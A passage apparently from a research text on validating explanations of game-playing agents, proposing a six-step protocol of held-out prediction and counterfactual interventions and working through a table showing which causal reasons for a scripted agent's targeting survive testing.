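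Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents and found that many of the explanations can't be proved wrong. They turned such explanations into hypotheses and tested them by making counterfactual changes in Atari games. They concluded that the maps are best used as an exploratory tool. The same kind of test would work for TSCI's masks and for a causal graph learned from a log.

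A full check could combine the three standards as follows.

1. Divide the log by whole episodes, for example 60% for discovery and 40% for prediction. Don't remove episodes because of how they ended.
2. Run several algorithms on the first part, as Dhami and Kersting did for Killer, and repeat each one on resampled episodes. To test recovery, run the same algorithms on a script for the same game.
3. Predict the actions in the second part. Compare the score with that of a model that uses every feature and with that of a rule that repeats the last action. Report the steps where the agent changes its action separately, since repeating the last action fails at all of them.
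4. Write down what each arrow implies before changing anything: which feature to change, whether the action becomes more or less likely, and by how much. Include a feature that the agent can't observe, as a control.
5. Intervene on the agent. Save the simulator's state, change one feature, and run both versions with the same random numbers. Record whether the change affects the world or only the network's input. If two features always agree, change each one separately and then both together.
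6. Report every arrow that any algorithm found, with its predicted and measured effects.

The smaller the predicted effect, the more runs are needed to test it. Suppose an agent takes some action about half the time, and the runs with and without the change are independent. Reliably detecting a difference of 50 percentage points takes about 16 runs of each kind, while detecting a difference of one point takes about 39,000. Using the same random numbers in both versions usually reduces the number of runs needed, because chance events no longer differ between them. When a coefficient is very small, dropping the arrow may be more sensible than testing it.

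We can see how step 6 would work for Killer without running the game, because the script determines the results. For each reason that the three algorithms gave for targeting the enemy, the table shows what would happen if it changed while the player was on its way to the enemy. These results don't account for Killer's rare random moves.

| Reason given | Algorithms that found it | Change | Killer's response | Does the reason survive? |
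|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was already targeting the enemy | All three | Turn the player towards the coin for one step | Turns back to the enemy | No |
| It had not hit the enemy | All three | Let it hit the enemy, but keep the enemy on the board | Targets the enemy again | No |
| It had collected the power-up | Lasso and Granger | Take the power-up from the player without putting it back on the board | Still targets the enemy | No |
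| The power-up was gone | Lasso and Granger | Put a new power-up on the board | Targets the power-up | Yes |
| The enemy existed | VARLiNGAM | Remove the enemy | Targets the goal | Yes |

All three algorithms found two of the reasons, and both fail when checked against the agent. Two other reasons pass, one of which was found by only one algorithm. Ranking the reasons by how many algorithms found them would have put the wrong ones first. The algorithms used the same log, features and one-step lag, so they could easily produce the same error.
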